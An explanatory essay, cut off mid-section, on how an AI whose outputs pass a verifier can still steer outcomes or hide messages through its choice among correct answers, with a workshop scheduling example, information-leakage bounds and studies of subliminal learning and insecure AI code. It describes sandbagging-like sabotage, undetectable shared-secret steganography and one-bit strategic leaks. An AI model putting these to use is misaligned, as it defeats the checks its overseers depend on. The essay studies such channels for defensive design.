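# Choice among verifier-accepted answers as a channel of AI influence

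## What choice is left to an AI whose answers are all checked?

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but a short program can confirm that every step follows from the ones before it. People can therefore use answers from an AI system that nobody fully trusts, as long as they accept only those that pass a check. A sound check rejects every wrong answer. But many questions have more than one right answer, and the AI chooses which one to give. That choice gives it some influence over what happens next, even if all its answers are correct.

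A check, or verifier, is a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer against a written specification, which states the conditions an answer must meet. The accepted set is all the answers to a given question that pass the check, and N is the number of answers in it. A perfect check accepts exactly the answers that meet the specification. It guarantees that the answer delivered is in the accepted set but doesn't determine which of the N answers it is, because all of them pass.

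Suppose a workshop has one machine and four jobs, A, B, C and D, each for a different customer. The machine runs one job in each of four one-hour slots, and A has to run before B because it produces a part that B needs. A comes before B in half of the 24 possible orders, so twelve schedules meet the specification. If the AI returns its schedule as four lines of text, one per job, and the check accepts the lines in any sequence, each schedule can be written in 24 ways and 288 different texts would pass. All twelve schedules meet the specification equally well, but the customers may prefer some to others, since C runs first in three of them and last in another three.

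An AI that always returned one of the three schedules that put C first would never fail the check. It would be steering, which means choosing among the accepted answers to serve an aim other than correctness. That aim is a hidden objective if the people who asked for the schedule do not know about it.

### The genie behind the filter

Paul Christiano described an early version of the problem in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong. He imagines a genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers together and wants to destroy human civilization. The genie is trapped in a bottle and can affect the world only by speaking through a filter. The bottle's owner can have the filter change or block the genie's messages in any way. The owner can also destroy the genie or release it into another world, from which it cannot reach ours.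 The genie wants release more than anything else, which gives the owner leverage over it.

The owner would naturally ask such a genie for a solution that a program can verify. Christiano's examples are a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem in 2010) and a physical theory that accounts for a large body of unexplained data. In the simplest scheme, the filter blocks every message that is not a solution, and the owner commits to freeing the genie if a solution comes through and destroying it otherwise. This gives the genie a strong reason to solve the problem, and nothing false can pass the filter.

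Christiano immediately rejects the scheme. A valid proof can contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the genie more influence, and a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. Even a filter that worked perfectly would accept both. The genie could also signal through the timing of its reply, so in a later version of the scheme the filter accepts messages only during, say, the first ten minutes and always reports at exactly ten minutes. Finally, the genie could refuse to answer, which is why the story needs the threat of destruction.

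In the comments on Christiano's post, Vladimir_Nesov asked why anyone would need an elaborate procedure if the genie's incentives already made it honest, since the owner could just ask in plain English. jimrandomh answered that the danger was correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you", because the proof checker already deals with incorrect information. These degrees of freedom are whatever the specification leaves open. Christiano had proposed removing them through a series of yes-or-no questions, but the proposal drew objections about whether the genies would cooperate with each other, and Christiano added a note to the post saying that the scheme does not work.

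### Exploitable search

The genie is a worst case, but the same problem can arise in ordinary work and without superhuman malice. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes it for tasks like coding and research advice. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Because such tasks have many acceptable solutions, a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those of the people it works for, could pick solutions that are correct and still do harm. For example, it could write code that leaves more room for a future attack, or code with information hidden in it for later misbehaviour. Pfau and colleagues call this the exploitable search problem.

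Their worked example is research sabotage. A team asks an AI for open-ended advice on which experiments to run first. A deceptive AI may give sound advice while systematically failing to mention things the team has overlooked.

The word "systematically" matters because Pfau and colleagues are concerned with low-stakes tasks, where no single failure is a catastrophe. They had argued earlier that methods for supervising AI systems could give safety guarantees for such tasks. But many different answers may satisfy the measure by which people reward the AI (honesty, for instance), and an AI could exploit that freedom in the same direction over many queries. In the workshop, one morning with C in front is no evidence that the AI favors C, because picking evenly at random among the twelve schedules would put C in front on a quarter of all mornings. A year of mornings with C in front could be worth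 a significant amount of money to customer C, yet a perfect check applied to one schedule at a time would have passed every schedule.

The formal version replaces the yes-or-no check with a score. For each question x the AI produces an output y, which is graded by a known reward function R(x, y). The AI has to keep its average reward within a small margin of what an efficient agent could achieve, which rules out visibly bad work. Within that margin, it tries either to maximize a second, secret reward function or to use its choice of y as a channel for information unrelated to x. The problem is to design a training game whose outcome blocks one or the other with little loss in R, and the proposal in the post is a zero-sum game between two players.

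### Sending a message and producing an effect

These two goals are two different uses of the same freedom, and the difference affects which defences can work.

The first use is to send a message. Someone who knows the AI's code could number the twelve workshop schedules and read off a number each morning from the order in which the jobs run, which is enough to name a month. The recipient might be a person, another AI system or a later run of the same one. Hiding a message in output that looks ordinary is called steganography. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes its classical setting, which has a sender, a receiver and an auditor. The sender passes a message over a channel that the auditor can read, using a code that the receiver knows and the auditor does not. In the original story, which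 the paper traces to a 1984 paper by Simmons, the sender and receiver are prisoners planning an escape while a warden watches them.

The second use doesn't need a recipient to decode anything. When the AI puts customer C first every morning, C benefits because the machine runs C's job early, even if C doesn't know about the favour. The research-advice example works the same way, since the team runs the experiments the AI mentions and misses the problem it leaves out.

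Christiano's two examples differ in this respect. The threat inside the proof works only if somebody reads and understands it, while the program that is secretly a destructive AI works when somebody runs it.

The two uses are related, however. Pfau and colleagues say, roughly, that blocking the channel also blocks the secret reward, because an AI that can put little information of its choosing into y will have difficulty using y to optimize anything else. The workshop example shows why this is plausible. An AI that favours C returns different schedules from one that favours D, so an observer who knew the AI favoured one of them could soon tell which. The schedules carry information about the hidden objective even if no one intended a message. This is why it makes sense to measure the AI's freedom in bits, at most log2 N per answer, even when there is no recipient. Pfau and colleagues care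 mostly about the secret reward, and they value the channel version partly because it can be stated without specifying that reward.

A method that detects hidden messages may not detect an AI's influence. Anwar and colleagues propose to detect steganography by its effects. The auditor gives the same message to the receiver and to a "sentinel", a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code, and measures how much the message improves each one's performance on a task. The receiver's gain minus the sentinel's gain is the steganographic gap, and a positive gap means that the message contains something only the receiver can use. One of their illustrations is AI reasoning that contains encoded hints for passing difficult software tests. An agent that can decode the hints passes far more often than one that cannot. On the mornings with C in front, the gap should be zero even though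 the AI is steering as hard as it can, because there is no code to give any receiver an advantage over the sentinel.

### What steering is not

A wrong answer violates the specification, and a perfect check stops it. A schedule with B ahead of A never reaches the workshop.

A flaw in the check lets through an answer that violates the specification. If the program that compares the slots of A and B has a bug, the AI may learn to exploit it. Repairing the program fixes this problem but doesn't prevent steering, because the AI can still choose among the same twelve valid schedules.

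Steering is harder to separate from a bad specification. Christiano concedes that an owner may be in trouble if a generic solution to the problem is harmful. For example, perhaps almost all cancer cures would also wipe out humanity. The AI's choice would then hardly matter, because a cure picked at random would be just as deadly, and the fault would lie in what people asked for. Steering causes harm when most accepted answers are harmless but the AI picks one of the few that are not.

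People can reduce steering by adding whatever else they care about to the specification, but only up to a point. The workshop could add a rule that C must not run first, which removes three schedules and leaves nine, but the AI can still favour D among those nine. The rule would also be odd, because there is nothing wrong with running C first on a given day. The workshop objects to a pattern across many days and the reason behind it, and a specification for one day's schedule cannot express either. A rule about the whole month could limit how often C goes first, but the AI would still choose the days.

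The most closely related behaviour is deliberately poor work, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Pfau and colleagues say that sandbagging usually means doing badly on a well-defined measure, whereas the AI in their example still earns a high reward. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that people would prefer advice that pointed out the overlooked problem to advice that did not, as long as they could recognize the problem, so the silent AI is underperforming. The commenter's central case is an answer that does well on everything people can check to any extent but also, very subtly, does something else, such as adding a security vulnerability or persuading the reader of something unrelated.

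The reply under the post described two situations in which sabotage would still differ from ordinary sandbagging. In one, the AI can easily find a harmful solution, but it is hard to produce an argument that would let a human see the harm. In the other, people can recognize any single catastrophic step but not a defection that the AI sets up across many steps, for instance because no reviewer sees all the earlier ones. The commenter granted that such cases were possible but still held that the example as worded describes sandbagging. That seems right, because completeness is a standard that people could in principle apply to advice, and an AI that leaves out the most useful item has given worse advice by that standard. The workshop is a cleaner case, since its specification contains no standard by which a schedule that puts C first is worse than the other nine.

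### Designs that release only verified output

The problem bears most directly on designs in which the check is the main source of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such designs. Each has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines mathematically which of those effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The British research agency ARIA funds work in this direction. According to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the programme set out in 2024 to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeeper" frameworks. The programme has since changed direction. In an interview ARIA published in November 2025, its director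 described widening part of the work from the control of physical systems to a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, which reflects a thesis updated in May 2026, puts that toolkit and its use in cybersecurity first.

A gate is appealing partly because the AI behind it need not be trustworthy. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, another LessWrong post, describes a simple version in which an unsafe AI system drives the car while simpler, provably safe code restricts its outputs to those that respect formal rules of safe driving. But the AI still chooses among the outputs the gate allows, and the less people trust the AI, the more that choice should worry them.

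A commenter on that post raised this, noting that a gate would have to limit or remove any bits it did not account for. Another commenter partly disagreed, arguing that steganography is useful only if something outside can detect and interpret the hidden message, and that if outside systems can detect it, the gate can and should be able to do so too.

The argument has some force against messages that anyone could understand. The genie's threat has to make sense to the people who read the proof, and a gate that reads at least as well as they do has a chance of spotting it. The argument fails where the recipient has information that the gate lacks. Suppose the workshop expects an even spread over the twelve schedules, and the AI and its recipient share a list of secret random numbers from one to twelve. Each morning the AI adds the next secret number to the number it wants to send, wrapping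 around from twelve to one, and returns the schedule with the resulting number. The recipient subtracts the secret number to recover the message. To everyone else, all twelve schedules turn up equally often and in no pattern, just as they would under an honest random choice. Anwar and colleagues explain that when a scheme is perfectly secure, its messages are statistically indistinguishable from innocent ones, so nobody can detect it from the messages alone. The two sides do need a shared secret, and a gate that kept them from acquiring one would make this much harder. The argument does not apply to steering through ordinary effects, because it assumes a recipient.

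David Dalrymple (davidad), first author of the guaranteed-safe paper, said in the exchange that he was thinking about the problem. Rather than relying on detection, his remedies all try to reduce the AI's choice among accepted answers or keep the AI from controlling that choice: provably unique answers, normalization, a box that users can only query, an upper bound on the number of behaviourally different solutions, and entropy regularization combined with certified randomness. The first two cover what he called the easier cases. For most real-world problems, he wrote, many strategies satisfy the specification equally well but behave differently.

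## How many bits does the choice carry, and what can they change?

The four-job workshop is too small to show how the measures of the AI's choice differ, so from here on the workshop has ten jobs and ten one-hour slots. Jobs A to E belong to five different customers, the other five jobs are identical, and the check requires only that A run before B. Ten jobs have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Exactly half pass, because swapping A and B turns every passing order into a failing one and vice versa. So N = 10!/2 = 1,814,400.

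A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely, and b bits can distinguish 2^b possibilities. Someone who sees only the schedule can distinguish at most N possibilities, one for each accepted order. The schedule therefore carries at most log2 N bits, which is the value of b for which 2^b equals N. The limit here is 20.8 bits, enough to encode any four-letter word.

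A cleverer code can't beat this limit. Suppose the AI knows a secret with M equally likely values. Without seeing the schedule, someone guesses the secret correctly with probability 1/M. Someone who sees the schedule can at best assign one guess to each of the N possible orders, and those guesses cover at most N of the M values. Their chance of guessing correctly is therefore at most N/M, or N times the chance without the schedule. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* proves the exact version for programs that turn a secret input into a public output. If the program uses no randomness and all secrets are equally likely, the leak is log2 of the number of possible outputs.

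The AI reaches the limit only if it can find every accepted answer, which is easy for schedules and often hard for proofs. An AI that can find only two proofs of a theorem can convey at most one bit by choosing between them, however many proofs exist. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) gives a matching lower limit for a protocol in which a message between AI agents enters the shared record only after a small verifier accepts it. If the agents can encode equally likely secrets in their choice among valid alternatives, and the receiver almost never misreads them, the leak is about log2 of the number of alternatives. A stricter format doesn't reduce the leak as long as the alternatives remain. It does help with differences that have no practical effect, such as which of the five identical jobs comes first, which a later section covers.

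### Adding up over many answers

Bits from separate answers add, because two mornings allow N × N pairs of schedules and log2 of N × N is twice log2 N. Over 250 working days, the workshop's schedules can carry about 5,200 bits, enough for twenty 256-bit encryption keys. The sum also applies when the AI adapts each answer to what has happened so far. Tailor proves that if each message leaks at most a certain number of bits given everything before it, the whole transcript leaks at most the sum of those limits.

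This complicates any design that relies on each answer being too short to do harm. One example is the low-bandwidth Oracle in Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An Oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions, and this one must pick from a list of answers that people believe to be safe, such as all messages up to 5 bits long. If a question has 1,024 possible answers, picking one takes 10 bits. Two Oracles could supply 5 bits each, but two messages that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept the split only if people can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second. They also want each Oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer. The workshop couldn't run such a test on Monday's schedule, because all the accepted orders are equally correct.

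An AI that may refuse to answer has N + 1 choices when N answers would be accepted. The option to refuse adds almost no information when there are 1.8 million accepted orders, but it raises the total from zero bits to one when there is only one accepted answer. If each of 30 mornings has exactly one acceptable schedule and the AI may refuse on any of them, the pattern of refusals can carry 30 bits. If the workshop gets rid of the AI after its first refusal, only 31 patterns are possible (a refusal on one of the 30 mornings, or none), which can carry just under 5 bits.

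Smith describes the same difference between guessing a password and searching for a number. Each password guess gets a yes or a no, which counts as one bit, but k guesses can lead to only k + 1 different results because a yes ends the search. Asking whether a secret number is above or below a given value also counts as one bit, but k such questions can lead to 2^k different results. The total number of bits always gives a valid upper limit, though it can be far too high when one of the two answers ends the search.

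People have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating how much a channel can carry. Many security tools for ordinary programs ignore whether a program halts, and a common defence is that halting reveals at most one bit. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that it can reveal more. A program can count upward, print a zero at each step and hang when it reaches a secret number. Anyone who counts the zeros then knows the secret, and a 32-bit number leaks in under six seconds.

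The time at which an answer arrives can also carry information. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) distinguishes a storage channel, where different replies all take the same time, from a timing channel, where the reply is always the same and only its timing varies. The workshop's AI may have both. If an observer can tell ten arrival times apart, each order can arrive at any of ten times, and the schedule carries another 3.3 bits. Christiano's filter closes the timing channel by always reporting at exactly ten minutes. Tailor's protocol sets an explicit allowance for information carried outside the messages, including by timing and the details of calls to software tools, and adds it to the limit on the messages themselves.

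### Vetoing random draws

The AI can have influence even if somebody else produces the answers. Suppose the workshop draws up to R schedules at random from the accepted set, one at a time, and the AI may veto each one. The process ends when the AI approves a schedule, so there are only R + 1 possible results: the workshop uses one of the R draws, or it gets no schedule. The AI therefore controls log2(R + 1) bits. That is about 10 bits for a thousand draws and 2.6 bits for five, compared with 5 bits for five independent yes-or-no decisions.

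Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, proved this limit for a method that combines several AI models, some of them possibly hostile (covered in a later section). Whatever the hostile models do, the result is the same as if the trusted models had made R independent draws and an adversary who saw them all had then chosen among R + 1 options, namely any one of the draws or no answer. Kalai and colleagues warn that the limit applies to one prompt and that repeated calls can add to the leak.

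### What the bits can buy

Customer C cares about going first, and we can convert that outcome into bits. If an outcome occurs in a fraction f of the N accepted answers, an AI that forces it has only fN answers left to choose from. Forcing it therefore uses log2 N − log2(fN) = log2(1/f) bits. C goes first in a tenth of the accepted orders, so putting C first uses 3.3 bits and leaves 17.5 for other purposes.

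| Outcome | Share of accepted orders | Bits needed to force it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C runs before D | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| A runs first | 1/5 | 2.3 |
| C runs first | 1/10 | 3.3 |
| C runs first and D last | 1/90 | 6.5 |
| C, D and E run first, in that order | 1/720 | 9.5 |
| One particular order | 1/1,814,400 | 20.8 |

Putting A first takes fewer bits than putting C first because more of the accepted orders start with A. No accepted order starts with B, so no number of bits can put B first.

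An AI can also steer by making an outcome more likely without forcing it. Measuring this takes a reference distribution, which is a trusted probability distribution over answers that serves as the standard of comparison. For the workshop, the natural one gives every accepted order the same chance. Let Q(y) be the chance of answer y under the reference distribution and P(y) its chance when the AI has its say. Suppose that no answer becomes more than 2^b times likelier, so that P(y) ≤ 2^b × Q(y) for every y. Then, for any set E of bad answers:

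P(E) = the sum of P(y) over all y in E  
≤ 2^b × the sum of Q(y) over all y in E = 2^b × Q(E).

So any bad event becomes at most 2^b times as likely. The two lines come from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which aims to stop AI models from reproducing copyrighted works. Its reference model never had access to the copyrighted work, so it would almost never reproduce a long text from it by accident, and that tiny chance stays small when multiplied by a modest factor.

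The inequality holds for every set E at once, so it applies even when people don't know which answers are bad, as with a hidden objective. The same sum also makes precise the rough claim in *Unexploitable search* that blocking the channel limits a secret reward. If the secret reward is never negative, an AI held to b bits can raise the average reward to at most 2^b times its average under the reference distribution. In the workshop example, one bit lets C go first on at most 20% of mornings instead of 10%, and two bits on at most 40%. The limit reaches 100% at 3.3 bits, the same figure as in the table.

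The veto shows how tight the inequality is. If the AI chooses among five trusted draws, a particular order can come out only if it is among the five, and the chance of that is at most five times its reference chance. C has a 10% reference chance of going first, so it can go first on at most 50% of mornings. The true maximum is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, because the AI needs at least one draw with C in front. The bound is higher because it counts a morning twice if two of the draws have C in front. This double counting hardly matters for rare outcomes. An outcome with a reference chance of one in a thousand can rise to 0.499%, against a bound of 0.5%.

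These figures are shares of all mornings, including those on which the AI refuses. An AI that refuses whenever none of the five draws puts C first will refuse on 59% of mornings, and every schedule it delivers will put C first. How often C goes first therefore depends heavily on what the workshop does after a refusal. If it asks once more with five new draws, the AI has had ten draws in total, and C goes first on 65% of mornings. If it keeps asking until it gets a schedule, C always goes first. A safer rule is to use one last random draw that the AI can't veto. The AI then effectively has six draws, and C goes first on 47% of mornings.

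### Why an average is a weaker guarantee

Many papers measure leaks by mutual information, the average number of bits an output reveals about a secret. An average can hide a rare but very large effect.

Suppose the AI returns an honest random schedule 99 times out of 100, and the other time returns one particular order that does serious damage for reasons nobody at the workshop has noticed. This raises the chance of the damage from 1 in 1.8 million to 1 in 100, a factor of about 18,000, or 14 bits. The usual average measure of how far the AI's distribution P has moved from the reference Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log2(P(y)/Q(y)) over the AI's own answers. Here it is only 0.13 bits. Using 0.13 as b in the inequality would wrongly imply that the damage becomes at most 9% more likely.

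Vyas and colleagues have a version of their result for the KL divergence, but it needs the extra assumption that the logarithm of the ratio stays close to its average except with some small probability. That probability is then added to the bound. In the example, the exceptions are the damaging mornings, and the added term is 1%, which accounts for all of the damage.

Smith makes the same case with two programs that handle a 128-bit secret number. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last 17 bits. The mutual information between the secret and the output is 16.2 bits for the first program and 17 bits for the second, so by the usual measure the first is slightly safer. Yet an observer of the first program can guess the secret correctly at least one time in eight, while an observer of the second has one chance in 2^111.

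*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines a measure called maximal leakage that avoids the problem. If the maximal leakage is l bits, seeing the output multiplies the chance of guessing any function of the secret by at most 2^l, even if the observer chooses the function afterwards. Mutual information is never larger than maximal leakage and is often smaller, so it underestimates the threat.

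However, maximal leakage is hard to estimate from records. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs. A workshop with 1.8 million accepted orders and one schedule a day will never have enough. It needs a limit that follows from how it gets its schedules, such as the counts in this section. Both log2 N and log2(R + 1) cap the factor itself, not just its average.

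Tailor's result about adding up bits uses mutual information and shares its weakness, but ratios accumulate in the same way. If each morning's ratio is at most 2^b whatever happened before, the ratio for k mornings is at most 2^(kb). Under the strictest settings Tailor tested, the estimated mutual information was 0.0636, and the decoders did no better than chance. Tailor treats these measurements as evidence, not proof, which seems wise because the damaging schedule needed so little average leakage.

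### One bit on the right fact

Even a correct limit on the largest ratio can make a channel seem safer than it is. In 1973 Butler Lampson asked how a customer can use a service program without the program passing the customer's confidential data to the program's owner. The owner has to receive a bill, and the program can hide data in the exact amount. Lampson advised closing such channels where possible and otherwise shrinking them. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that shrinking them gives much less protection when the program and the owner are both capable AI agents.

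Unlike an ordinary program, a strategic agent can choose to leak the fact whose disclosure would do the most harm, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. If the sending and receiving agents can both see which fact matters most, the message doesn't have to identify it, and one bit is enough to send a yes or a no.

Suppose the workshop's AI has access to the customers' accounts, and a competitor of customer C can see the machine from across the street. The AI could schedule C before D to signal to the competitor that C is in financial trouble, or after D to signal that C is fine. This takes one bit, the fewest of any outcome in the table, and every schedule passes the check.

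None of this contradicts the 2^b bound, which allows one bit to at most double the chance of a right guess. If the competitor starts with even odds, one bit raises that chance from 50% to 100%. If the chance starts at one in a million, doubling it makes little difference.

Moskowitz and Kang had made a related point about short messages three decades earlier. In their example, the first symbol takes one tick of a clock to send, the second two, the third four, and so on. The channel's capacity, meaning its long-run rate in bits per tick, is zero, yet it can deliver a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. They proposed that designers also adopt a "small message criterion", which would set how much leakage is tolerable for a given message length, transmission time and accuracy.

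Schroeder de Witt does not dispute the classical limits on leakage, only the step from little leakage to little harm. That step is valid if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The communicating parties lack the shared knowledge that would make a harmful fact stand out to both of them.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them. (Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to state the fact.)

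The first two are not much help with an AI behind a check. People use a check because they can't rule out that the AI is strategic, and an AI that steers through ordinary effects, like putting C first, has no partner and so needs no shared knowledge. That leaves capacity, and reducing it works as designers expect when the harm takes many bits, as copying out a customer's complete accounts does. But a yes-or-no fact has an entropy of at most one bit, and for a diagnosis that one person in a hundred has, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

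Limiting the channel to less than the fact's entropy doesn't make such a fact safe, either. Through a channel with a capacity of half a bit, a recipient can still guess an even-odds fact correctly 89% of the time. Limiting maximal leakage to half a bit would reduce this to 71%, still well above chance. Schroeder de Witt concludes that for facts like these, the channel must be almost entirely eliminated. Where that is impossible, designers should ensure that whatever gets through can't cause unacceptable harm.

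Schroeder de Witt says the argument is not a new theory of communication and that the study of information flow already weighs leaks by their value to an adversary. Maximal leakage even covers the most damaging fact automatically, since it applies to every function of the secret. The argument is useful mainly as a warning to designers who assume that a few bits can do only a little harm, and as a warning it seems right.

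### A budget of two bits a day

In a comment under *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, Dalrymple suggested keeping the capacity available for steganography very low and added that "maybe 2 bits per day is okay". He had in mind messages to people, insecure computer systems and equipment that synthesizes biological sequences. Two bits are enough to select one of four distinguishable answers each day. The ten-job workshop, at 20.8 bits a morning, exceeds that limit by about ten times.

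The budget protects long secrets well. A 256-bit key would take 128 days to leak, so a workshop that changed its keys every month would leak at most 60 bits of each key. The budget also protects well against rare accidents if it limits the largest ratio. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance each morning rises to at most four in a million, or about one in a thousand over a working year.

Limiting the choice to two bits each morning does little for customer D, who wants C to stop going first. In the ten-job workshop, two bits could put C first on 100 mornings a year instead of 25. In the four-job workshop, where C goes first in a quarter of the accepted schedules, two bits could put C first every day. The competitor across the street would still know about C's finances after the first morning, because that message takes only one bit.

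How the workshop meets the budget also matters. It could cut the accepted set to four schedules, but if one of them puts C first, the AI can return that one every morning, because f has risen from a tenth to a quarter. Keeping all 1.8 million orders and limiting the ratio to 4 would let the AI put C first on at most 40% of mornings. For problems with too many solutions to count, Dalrymple hopes to bound the KL divergence between the system's behaviour and a kind of average of all correct behaviours. KL divergence is an average measure, so a two-bit budget on it would have allowed the AI to return the seriously damaging schedule once in a hundred mornings, which took only 0.13 bits.

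## Has this kind of influence been seen in real models?

The limits worked out so far describe what an AI could do by choosing among accepted answers. Most of the evidence about how real models use that choice comes from experiments on language models, the AI systems that write text and code.

### Preferences that pass through filtered numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they call subliminal learning, and they published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. They take a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, and give it a task unrelated to the trait. They filter references to the trait out of its output, then train a "student" model on what is left. In the main experiment, the output consists only of numbers. According to Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of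 a GPT-4.1 teacher mentioned its favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite.

The filter is a strict check. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on smaller models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Their teacher continues a list of three-digit numbers, and the filter discards any answer that is badly formatted or contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. It blocks the word "cat" but accepts every well-formed list. Naming a favourite animal takes only a few bits. There are 900^10 lists of ten numbers between 100 and 999, so one list can carry up to 98 bits, and each student trained on 10,000 answers.

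Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Misalignment passed to students as well as animal preferences did, and students of a misaligned teacher produced harmful outputs even though the filter had removed numbers with negative associations. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed to the student in all eight new training tasks tested.

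Part of the signal can lie in a pattern that appears only across many answers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers. They then took lists from the unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw at those frequencies, so that each number was independent of all the others. In Pythia, a family of small models, students trained on these artificial lists still showed 40–92% of the original effect. In another family, OLMo, the share was only 5–36%, and earlier researchers had found that related changes removed most of the effect in other models. But at least in Pythia, much of the preference lies in which numbers appear slightly too often over thousands of answers, which a filter that checks one list at a time can't detect.

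The workshop would face a similar problem if it trained a replacement AI on a year of accepted schedules. The replacement might learn to put C first, which anyone could notice in the records. It might also pick up traits of the old AI unrelated to scheduling.

The signal looks like a side effect of the teacher's internal state rather than something the teacher planned. Nief and colleagues' example prompt does tell the teacher to imbue its answers with its love for the animal, but Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, got the effect without such a prompt. They measured the average shift that a "you love cats" prompt causes in the model's internal activity, then added that shift directly while the model wrote numbers. They call the shift a steering vector, which is unrelated to steering among accepted answers. Students trained on these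 numbers acquired the preference. When the researchers kept the prompt but removed the shift, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

### When the effect vanishes

Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Blank and colleagues attribute this to differences in how models represent the same concept. When they added OLMo's own shift for a trait to OLMo, OLMo became worse at predicting the numbers that a different model, Qwen, had written under the same trait.

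Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on how the student is trained and tested. Most of these experiments leave the student's original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, whose rank determines its size. A Qwen student learning to like wolves gave wolf answers 8.9% of the time before training. After training, the rate was 1.0% with a rank of 2, 50.4% with a rank of 32, and 10.3% with a rank of 512. In the main experiments, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters. It also largely depended on the student seeing the same standing instructions in training and in the test. Without those instructions in the test, the rank-32 student's rate was 12.9%.

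Tang and colleagues disagree about the adapters, since they found transfer in Pythia with all parameters in training. They also found it between different models, though it was much weaker. They counted a student as a success only if it liked the target animal more than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
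| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the bottom two rows contain far more successes than chance would produce, so it seems too strong to call subliminal learning an artifact of adapters. Still, a student unrelated to the teacher usually learns very little. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) report the same dependence on relatedness when the student never sees the biased model's text, only the scores it gives as a judge. The trait passed to the student, but they detected no transfer when they built the judge on another model.

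### Code that works but is insecure

Developers usually accept AI-written code if it passes functional tests, which check whether the program does what people asked for. A program can pass them all and still let an attacker in. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens using SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests from real open-source projects. A human programmer once wrote each feature with a security flaw, which the project later fixed. The researchers confirmed that the flawed version passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, and that the fixed version passes both. So for each request, both secure and insecure programs can pass the functional tests, and the AI's choice determines which kind people get.

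The best system tested, SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the requests. Its code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of them, so about four in five working solutions had vulnerabilities.

Newer systems do better, mostly at writing code that works. *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, from Endor Labs, extends SusVibes to 200 tasks. (Endor Labs offers a security tool for coding agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.) In spring 2026 the coding tool Cursor got the same functional score, 84.9%, with GPT-5.5 and with Claude Opus 4.6, but 24.0% of the solutions were also secure with GPT-5.5, compared with 11.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. Functional tests alone would not have shown this difference. The website Uvik, which summarizes a later version of the leaderboard, gives a best secure score of 29.0%, for Cursor with Claude Fable 5.

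Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 32 models on 119 tasks that each ask for a single function. Each model attempted each task 100 times, and the researchers ran the resulting 380,800 programs through functional tests and simulated attacks. Among the newest flagship models, the share of attempts that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's code worked in 94% of attempts, so about 66% of its attempts both worked and were secure. The gap between working code and secure code shrinks if a model gets fifty attempts and needs only one of them to be secure, which suggests that models can often write a secure version but don't do so reliably.

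Habit and circumstance explain much of this pattern, and it doesn't look like steering. For example, among working programs that had to verify a digital signature, 73% of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4% of those in Python. Santos de Moura and colleagues traced the difference to the Python library, which requires the programmer to name an algorithm. A model steering toward insecure code would have little reason to spare Python. The SusVibes tasks also exist only because human programmers made the same mistakes.

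Most of these cases are better described as incomplete specifications. People want secure code, and they can test for many flaws once they think of them. Asking for security also helps. In published results that *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) uses for comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote correct and secure code in 56% of tasks without a security reminder and in 69% with a detailed one. But the model's habits still determine whatever the tests and the request don't cover.

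### Irrelevant words that change the code

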